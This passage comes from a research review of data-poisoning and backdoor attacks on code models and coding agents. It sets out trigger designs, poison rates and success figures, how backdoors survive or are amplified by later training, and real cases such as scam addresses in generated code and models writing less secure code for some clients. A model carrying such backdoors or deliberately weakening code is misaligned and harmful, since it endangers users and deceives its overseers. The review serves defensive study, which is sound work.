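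The effect is large for every weakness except SQL injection, where it disappears on random files. Cross-site scripting, the hardest payload for Aghakhani and colleagues, was the easiest here, so its rarity in public code did not protect this model. When Tran and colleagues added instructions to avoid the weakness to a separate set of test prompts, the rates changed by at most 0.5 percentage points. The attack also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where triggered prompts produced the weakness about 60 percentage points more often than other prompts.

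The attack counted as a success when CodeQL found a weakness in the generated code, so a programmer who ran CodeQL on the finished file would find the same weakness. Unlike CodeBreaker, which hides the payload, this attack hides only the trigger.

The attacker in *Poison with Style* also has to train and publish the model, and half of the examples in the poisoned dataset were malicious. When Tran and colleagues mixed this dataset with about 100,000 ordinary files and trained a smaller Qwen model on everything at once, in a preliminary test, the model behaved almost exactly like the original. Someone who can only contribute files to another developer's training set would face the same dilution, so the paper is better evidence about attacks through downloaded checkpoints than about attacks through public repositories.

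The conference abstract of *Poison with Style* reports a loss in normal performance of less than 5 percent, but the detailed results include larger losses. The original model solved 85.4 percent of HumanEval and 90.5 percent of MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The five poisoned models lost between 2.5 and 11.6 percentage points on these benchmarks. A user might still be satisfied with one of them, but anyone who compared it with the original would notice a difference.

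### Misleading descriptions of code

Some teams use a model to summarise each proposed change to their software, and reviewers read the summary before deciding whether to accept the change. If a backdoored model gives harmful code a harmless description, the reviewer may accept the code. The attacker wrote that code and so can put the trigger in it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested backdoor attacks on CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, three small models that many researchers use to summarize code. The paper first appeared in June 2025 as *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*. Wang and colleagues aimed to make the model give the same reassuring sentence as its summary of any Java function that contained the trigger. They tried three kinds of trigger, from a fixed line of code to text that a language model varied for each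 example.

With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the success rate was above 80 percent in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger. It exceeded 95 percent in all nine at poison rates above 0.5 percent. At poison rates below 1 percent, the sentence appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of summaries when the trigger was absent, and ordinary summaries were about as good as before.

Wang and colleagues then put 20 poisoned examples into much larger training sets. Half of the repositories in their data contributed at least 20 functions, so an attacker might be able to add that many with a single repository. Among 300,000 examples, the best combination still reached 82.9 percent, though PLBART never learned the backdoor. On the full set of 454,451, the highest rate was 14.1 percent and the others were below 3 percent. The abstract calls this last result a successful backdoor, but it was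 successful only in that the payload sometimes appeared.

The attack's success also depended on the batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the average success rate fell from above 80 percent with a batch size of 1 to below 5 percent with a batch size of 32. A poisoned example determines the whole adjustment when it is alone in a batch, but clean examples outweigh it in a larger one. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1 in most of their other tests, partly because it favoured the attack, so their main figures are close to a worst case. Large batches do not always prevent such attacks, since those by Aghakhani and colleagues worked with a batch size of 96.

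A fixed sentence is easy for an experimenter to count, but it would make a poor deception. A reviewer would probably be puzzled to see it above a function that did something else, and it would look odd repeated across several changes. A real attacker would want the model to describe each change believably while leaving out the harmful part. The experiments of Wang and colleagues do not show that a small amount of poison can teach a model to do this.

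### Wrong verdicts from detectors and search tools

A defect detector checks whether code contains a fault. In one example from *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023), a poisoned CodeBERT model correctly classified a C function as vulnerable, but classified it as safe when the trigger was present. An attacker could use such a backdoor to get faulty code past an automated check. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) describes similar attacks on clone detectors, which check whether two programs are copies of each other. A poisoned clone detector would let a plagiarised program pass as original. The paper also covers code repair, where the poisoned model returns a supposedly corrected program that contains a vulnerability.

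*CodePurify* (2024) tested four poisoning attacks on CodeBERT and CodeT5 across three tasks, including defect and clone detection, with poison rates of 1 and 5 percent. Without a defence, the average success rates were between 99 and 100 percent.

A clean detector also makes some of these mistakes, so *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) subtracts the clean detector's rate from the poisoned one's. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, poisoning randomly chosen examples raised the rate on defect detection by only 3.9 points for one trigger and 2.4 for another, and the results varied widely between runs. Choosing the examples more carefully raised it by 14.0 and 18.1 points. Normal accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 63.1 percent, which is low enough that the detector would have protected a team poorly even without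 an attack.

Code search tools rank existing code by how well it matches a request. An attacker puts a trigger in their own code, and a backdoored search model ranks that code higher. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) argues that programmers may easily pick this code because it appears among many normal results that they trust. *BadCS* (2023) reports effective attacks on four search models, whose normal search quality stayed the same or improved.

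According to Wang and colleagues, one attack on code search moved vulnerable code into the top 11 percent of the ranking. In a list of 1,000 results, the code could still be in 110th place, and few programmers read that far, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

### How much of this holds for current models?

The best-supported finding on newer models is that poisoning can make them write insecure code. To test their detector, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeated the Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker attacks on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They poisoned 84 models with about 7 billion parameters and six larger ones with up to 34 billion. When they supplied the first token of the payload, their method recovered the rest from the output of 82 of the 84 smaller models, so these models had clearly learned the payload. The test doesn't show how often a programmer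 would encounter it, because in normal use the model has to generate that first token itself.

These repeats used poison rates between 1 and 5 percent, at least five times the rate in the original TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker experiments. Tran and colleagues used an even larger share and also controlled the training, so neither group has shown that 0.2 percent is enough for a recent model. Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and none of these experiments involved poisoning a leading commercial model.

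The claim that poisoning leaves normal performance intact is less well supported. It comes largely from models that could hardly program. The smaller CodeGen models solved about 5 percent of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, so their scores could not fall far. Qwen2.5-Coder was much more capable, and all five versions that Tran and colleagues poisoned got worse. The coding agents of Syros and colleagues also got worse after poisoned fine-tuning alone.

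The evidence on misleading summaries and wrong verdicts comes from older kinds of models, such as CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART, which researchers fine-tune for one narrow task. Today a programmer is more likely to ask a general assistant to explain or review code. The assistant can give a paragraph of reasons and answer follow-up questions, and a backdoor would have to keep working throughout that conversation. It might, but experiments on models that give only a single sentence or a yes-or-no answer can't show whether it would.

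The training sets in these experiments were also all small compared with a public code crawl. The 160 poisoned files that Aghakhani and colleagues used would be about 0.00003 percent of the 528 million files in StarCoder 2's training set. To reach 0.2 percent of that set, an attacker would need more than a million files. It is unclear from these studies whether an attack would require that many. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled their training set and kept the same 160 poisoned files, Simple's success rate fell only from 41.9 to 36.3 percent, and TrojanPuzzle's hardly changed. But in Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 poisoned examples, the best attack's success rate fell from 82.9 to 2.2 percent when the training set grew from 300,000 to 454,451 examples.

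## How much poisoned data is enough, and does later training remove it?

In one large experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made models of very different sizes output gibberish. When another group tried 250 documents with a payload that could harm an agent's user, the finished agents never produced it. Later training on clean data removes some backdoors, weakens others and leaves some unchanged, and in one case it made a dormant backdoor far stronger.

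### A small, fixed number of documents

Researchers used to describe an attacker's resources as a share of the training data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million poisoned tokens. Developers train larger models on more data, so if an attack always needed the same share, the attacker would have to write more text for each new generation of models, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

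Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set, and they ran every version three times.

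The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 50. They had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text is visibly broken at that level. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

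The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison rate for the largest model was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

For the smallest model, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035 percent of the data, about 22 times as large a share. The backdoor worked in both models. With so few poisoned documents, a filter would have to catch nearly all of them to prevent the attack.

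Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters at poison rates between 0.1 and 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

In fine-tuning, the amount of clean data mattered slightly. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, then fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

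ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches a ceiling of 86 percent. By this formula, an attacker needs about 15 poisoned examples among 1,000 to reach half of that ceiling, and about 19 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is only a guide within the range they tested.

The number of poisoned examples required for an attack also depends on training settings that an outsider doesn't know. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned ones for a success rate above 80 percent at the highest learning rate, and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. The 20 poisoned examples that Wang and colleagues used may have been close to the minimum for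 their settings, which would help explain why the attack almost stopped working when the training set grew by about half.

The poison rate still matters for some effects, even when the number of poisoned examples is low. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the general loss of quality on clean text grows with the rate.

Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the 72-model experiment, points out that gibberish is an easy payload. It is unclear whether the same numbers hold for backdoored code, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve, or for models with more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, before any training to turn the models into assistants. Anthropic adds that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty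 is getting any document into the training set.

### A payload that an agent can run

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous payload and tracked it through the training that produced a finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with a poison rate of 0.1 percent. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands. This post-training included supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

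The payload was a command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to plant it in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that might already exist on a particular organisation's computers, so a user could set off the backdoor with an innocent request. The paths used in the test did not appear in the poisoned documents.

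For each trigger, the agents received about 1,000 prompts and answered each one 32 times. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload. This measure is relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but it is a poor guide to the risk in a single session, so the table also shows the percentage of individual answers that contained the payload. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after post-training.

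| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

With the rare trigger, the largest model produced the payload on only a small group of prompts. It did so at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 percent of prompts, and on those prompts the payload appeared in about 17 percent of attempts. If every prompt had had the same 1.8 percent chance at each attempt, the share with at least one success would have been 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32, or about 44 percent.

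Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. At 4 billion parameters, the range was much narrower, from 87.9 to 96.7 percent.

In Hu and colleagues' controls, models trained without poison never produced the payload, even when the prompt contained a trigger. The poisoned agents never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary terminal tasks. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from its test prompts, at most 0.06 percent of answers contained the payload.

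Tests of normal performance did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. The finished poisoned agents matched the reference command exactly on 11.5 percent of tasks, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean agent. These low scores also show how limited the agents were. They answered each request with a single command, whereas a commercial coding agent may work through dozens of steps. The payload was also a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues say they have not shown whether poisoning can teach an agent to write subtle weaknesses suited to each program.

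The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that state the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated a conversation in which an assistant follows the rule, the largest model reached only 3.2 percent for the ordinary trigger and 0.0 percent for the rare one, again counting any success in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned way of responding but does not correct what the model has learned as fact.

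Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the largest model and the rare trigger. At the full poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the attack succeeded on 20.0 percent of prompts. Success fell to 0.8 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent (50,000 documents), but was 1.4 percent at 0.0005 percent (2,500 documents). They attribute this reversal to noise, since they could do only one run at each rate. The 1.4 percent is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, and only 0.07 percent of individual answers contained the payload. The same tasks without the trigger never produced it, so a very unreliable backdoor probably did survive.

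Hu and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and none of the finished agents produced the payload in any of the 32 attempts.

### Does a larger model need more poison or less?

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference when the number of poisoned documents stayed the same, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much more vulnerable. The two groups varied different things, so their results are easier to reconcile than they look.

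In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, all models trained on the same amount of text with the same poison rate, so only model size changed. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data along with model size, so their largest model had the same 250 poisoned documents spread through 22 times as much text as the smallest. A larger model may learn more from each document, while the additional clean text weakens the poison's effect, and the two could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar. But when they halved or doubled the clean data for a model of fixed size, the result hardly changed, so there is little weakening for a larger model to offset.

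It may matter more that gibberish is so easy to learn. If every model learns the backdoor, the test can't show whether a larger model would have learned it from less poisoned data. Anthropic's charts fit this explanation. With 500 documents, the curves for all four model sizes overlap. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, while that of the larger models rose by 400 or more. It is harder for a model to learn to produce a harmful command and keep doing so after post-training, and the small models in Hu and colleagues' study mostly failed to do this.

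The number of documents is also a poor unit for comparing the two experiments. The 2,500 documents of Hu and colleagues made up 0.0005 percent of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, so each had about 200 tokens. Their 250 documents therefore contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. Their four runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because the amount of poisoned text was similar. The harmful command barely took hold in those runs, with final success rates of 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 and 1.4 percent.

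A direct test would keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary the model's size, as Souly and colleagues did, but with the harmful payload. Hu and colleagues did a few such runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, though larger models again had more clean data. The attack's success rate was 0.6 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8 percent at 1.7 billion and 0.8 percent at 4 billion. The rate at 1.7 billion was higher than in any of the three runs in which a model of that size was trained on about ten times as much poisoned data. With one run per size and such erratic results, nobody can yet say how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with model size for this kind of payload.

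Other studies do not consistently find that larger models are more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues saw this trend in only one of their four attacks. Graf and colleagues, who used web comments to plant a preference for one company over another, found the opposite after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the original effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. A preference has no trigger, so ordinary conversations may correct it in a way that they cannot correct a backdoor. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, but they are extrapolating from three sizes to models that are orders of magnitude bigger.

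### Safety training and pretraining backdoors

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early study of whether later training removes a backdoor. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, one of which made a model insert vulnerabilities into code. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors could survive all three. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially in smaller models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

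Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider could hardly arrange. They therefore poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data instead, then gave models of up to 7 billion parameters clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made some models write gibberish in response to every triggered prompt, and it survived even at a poison rate of 0.001 percent. Another made models reveal their private instructions, and a third made them prefer certain products or false claims. The fourth, a backdoor for obeying harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

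Later training may work best when it happens to teach the opposite of the payload. Zhang and colleagues' clean data included safe answers to harmful requests, which directly contradict a backdoor for obeying them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training on harmless answers similarly deactivated a backdoor for harmful ones. Souly and colleagues deliberately countered their German backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in one model, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Real defenders could seldom use this method because they would seldom know the payload.

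Unrelated clean data can also weaken a backdoor, but more slowly. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments with Llama, the backdoor had almost disappeared after about 100,000 harmless examples. Further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor only gradually, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

Hu and colleagues included plenty of safety data and normal terminal commands in post-training, but the backdoor survived. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Right after pretraining, it had averaged only 30.2 percent because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested that early checkpoint could have badly underestimated the backdoor.

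### Further training of coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied how further training affects a backdoor in a checkpoint that a developer got from someone else. They gave three coding models a backdoor that leaked login credentials in every triggered test. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of software repairs, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 repair tasks.

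| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Nearly all of the effect came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. In a variant of the test with the trigger near the start of a session, the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, a difference of six prompts out of 100. The smaller models' rates did not change.

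Backdoors can survive later training at higher rates than these. Zhan and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model whose backdoor they had strengthened before the clean training, and the backdoor still succeeded 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. However, planting the original backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the share of software problems the model solved from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, so few developers would have chosen to build on that checkpoint.

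The reinforcement learning that repaired Syros and colleagues' poisoned agents likewise left attack success essentially unchanged. This makes sense if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, because the agent then never produces the payload during training and low rewards cannot discourage it.

If the payload does appear in training, the reward can also strengthen it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's small commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 on partly poisoned data. At first, the planted behaviour appeared in at most 0.2 percent of answers. But the researchers had designed it to raise the model's score on typical training tasks, so ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data rewarded it. After that training, it appeared in 40 to 98 percent of answers to prompts like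 those in training, and in 13 to 30 percent of answers to unfamiliar ones.

The change could come late and suddenly. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the behaviour was absent from the training answers for the first 144 steps and appeared in nearly all of them by step 300. A variant of the attack raised the share of insecure code on new prompts from 6 to 72 percent, compared with 2 percent for an unpoisoned model. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety training led it to refuse a related variant that tried to make it advertise a product, but did not stop the main attack, which looked like normal tool use.

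This attack works only under demanding conditions. When Lai and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B checkpoint fine-tuned on data that was 2 percent poisoned, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor, so the successful run needed a higher poison rate. The model must also have internet access during reinforcement learning, and a developer can block or monitor that access.

### Removing an unknown backdoor on purpose

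Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger or payload. The defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the original backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments with agents based on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56 percent of the time. In the other cases, the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger set off the defender's payload instead.

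The next step, training the model to ignore the second trigger, was more reliable. Afterward, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5 percent in 35 of 40 tests. Models with several original backdoors were harder to clean, since planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36 percent of them. All the original backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the method may work less well on those learned in pretraining. Even where the method worked and the model no longer acted on the old trigger, Huang and colleagues found that some activity in its intermediate layers still responded to it.

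## Has poisoned data affected code models outside the laboratory?

Commercial models have written programs that connect to scam websites, and at least some of the addresses probably came from training data. But no public case shows that anyone has harmed a code model's users by deliberately poisoning its training data.

Discussions of "AI poisoning" often mix several kinds of evidence. In some cases, a model reproduces harmful material whose creators may never have thought about AI. In others, people announce that they are poisoning training data, but nobody can say whether it has worked. Researchers also poison their own models to study the effects. In July 2026, one such demonstration produced a poisoned model for about $100. This is evidence that an attack can be cheap, but it doesn't show that anyone has attacked a model people rely on.

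### The theft of 2,500 dollars

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT. The amount comes from the trader's posts on X, which heise online's *ChatGPT* and other news reports repeated. The trader also published the conversation, which *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step.

The trader wanted a script to buy tokens on the Solana blockchain, and ChatGPT's early drafts used only legitimate tools. Then the trader specified Pump.fun, a trading platform with no official way for outside programs to place orders. ChatGPT responded with code that sent the wallet's private key to an unofficial website. Anyone who has this key controls the wallet, so a legitimate service never asks for it. The code didn't run at first, and the trader debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds without noticing the danger. The wallet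 was empty within 30 minutes of the first successful run.

The website belonged to a larger theft operation. According to Chen and colleagues, the attackers had spread documentation for the website across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site where programmers share interfaces. The security firm Scam Sniffer found a GitHub user who had created several repositories for the scam, and concluded that the aim was to manipulate AI models. The repositories would also have deceived human programmers, so they are weak evidence of that aim.

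The address more likely came from a live web search than from the model's training data. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had just searched the web. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, described the case as AI poisoning, and Chen and colleagues use it to introduce their study of training data.

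The dates also suggest that the domain came from search rather than training data. The scammers had registered it about two months earlier, around September 2024. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so if the trader used either model, OpenAI collected its training data before the domain existed. Neither account identifies the model, so this isn't conclusive.

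A harmless stunt led to the same confusion between training data and search results. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers do not retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, although the post's title implies that their training data was poisoned.

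Blocking the site would fix a problem with search, but not one in a model's weights. The documentation in the trader's case could still have entered training data later. Chen and colleagues found the operation active in August 2025 under a slightly different address, and crawlers may have collected the documentation in the meantime.

### Scam addresses in generated code

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models write scam addresses into code without using search. They started with two public lists of scam sites, with about 307,000 entries in total, and found 28,570 pages that were still online and readable. Language models read the text of these pages and wrote about 265,000 programming requests based on it. The researchers gave the requests to four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. They checked every web address in the resulting programs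 with three services that track malicious sites, and counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

The mean rate of malicious programs was 4.24 percent across 12 pairings of a model that wrote the requests with a model that wrote the code. The rates for individual pairings ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 percent.

The figure of 1 in 24 programs containing a scam address comes from requests based on scam pages, so it does not establish the rate in ordinary use. The instructions for writing each request asked for the page's distinctive keywords, so that a model would draw on that page rather than a better one about the same subject. A request for help with a failing test is very different. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, researchers would need a sample of real requests.

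Chen and colleagues also built a harder test for newer models. They started with the 3,150 original requests (1.2 percent) for which all four models had written a malicious program. From these, they kept every request that did not mention a known scam address and a sample of those that did, then removed any that were not realistic programming requests. They gave the remaining 1,377 to seven models released in 2025.

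| Model | Malicious programs, percent of all requests | Malicious programs, percent of completed answers | Requests blocked by a content filter, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 22.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 8.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 45.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
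| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 0.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly because its filter blocked so many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its rate did not differ significantly from GPT-5's.

These percentages are even less representative of ordinary use than the 4.24 percent, because the test contains only requests that had already led four models to produce malicious code. Chen and colleagues therefore call their results stress-test rates.

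A later rerun suggests how much the selection matters. The test included only requests that GPT-4o had failed, but when Chen and colleagues tried the model again on all 1,377 in November 2025, it failed on only 50 percent. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance may also have contributed, because a hosted model can answer the same request differently on different days, and a test made up of unanimous failures will include some unlucky answers.

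It is also uncertain how many of the addresses came from training data, because a model can construct an address from the name of a service. In one example that Chen and colleagues give in full, the request names a Bitcoin service whose name is itself a web address. Several models just put "api" in front of it, and Grok's code included a comment that the address was assumed. A model could write this code without having seen the scam site in training.

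All four original models produced addresses at the same 2,029 malicious domains. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that each company's crawler had collected the same scams. But the models also received the same requests, so they may have made some of the same guesses. Memorized training data probably explains many of the other cases, since an address invented from nothing would rarely match a known scam. For a model with public training data, researchers could check whether the addresses were there by searching for them.

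The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tried caught few malicious programs. NVIDIA's guardrail model flagged at most 0.7 percent of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4 percent. The likely reason, as in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, is that a harmful connection looks much like a legitimate one.

Retrieval worked better, cutting GPT-4o's rate of malicious programs from 50.0 to 29.4 percent when Chen and colleagues let it search the web and told it to check the safety of every address in its code. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing that clearly identified the site as a scam, or the model wrote the code without any relevant results. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address against lists of malicious sites before the user sees the code. This would have caught every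 case in their experiment, because the same lists defined what counted as malicious. In practice it would miss scams that nobody has reported yet. Chen and colleagues found 62 such sites, which the maintainers of one list then confirmed and added.

Most of these scammers presumably built their pages to steal from visitors. A model that has learned the addresses has been contaminated, but the study provides no evidence that the scammers were targeting models.

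### Faulty code for AI crawlers

The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI models, but its effect is unknown. It provides links to poisoned data for website owners to hide in their pages. According to Futurism, a person involved in the campaign told *The Register* that the data consist of faulty code.

At least one outside programmer has built on the campaign. According to its documentation on docs.rs, the tool *Miasma* sends unwanted crawlers Poison Fountain's data, along with links back to the tool so that they keep collecting more. This shows that people are willing to distribute the data, but not that any developer has trained a model on it.

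Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect on a model, though a developer who noticed an effect would have little reason to announce it. There is some reason to expect a small effect. Faulty code without a trigger can only do general damage, and Halder and colleagues found that such damage grows with the poison rate. So although 250 documents can plant a backdoor, this campaign would need to supply a noticeable share of a huge training set. If it succeeded, the drop in coding scores would alert the developer. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks would also counteract the damage, because code that fails its tests earns no reward. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the campaign's.

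### Less secure code for some clients

Three security companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for some clients than for others. The most recent study comes from Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from open-weight models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, in which users register, log in and store private text. The requests differed only in the phrase identifying the client. Hirundo generated 190 applications for each named client and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public security benchmark.

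*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the applications written for a US defence contractor, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese one. Hirundo's headline figure of 19 percent is the relative increase between these two rates. Nearly half of the applications written for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private text, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Adding security instructions to the prompt did not help. With them, 74 percent of the US contractor's applications were exploitable, compared with 59 percent for a neutral client.

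Hirundo's statistical tests indicate that these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is much less certain. If all 190 applications in each group counted, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the US and Chinese contractors runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of software. The company sells the kind of fix it tested. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

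An earlier study used many more tasks but a less direct measure of security. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, each with 121 descriptions of the client, and repeated every combination five times. A language model rated the security of the answers, and its judgments of whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 percent of a sample of 85.

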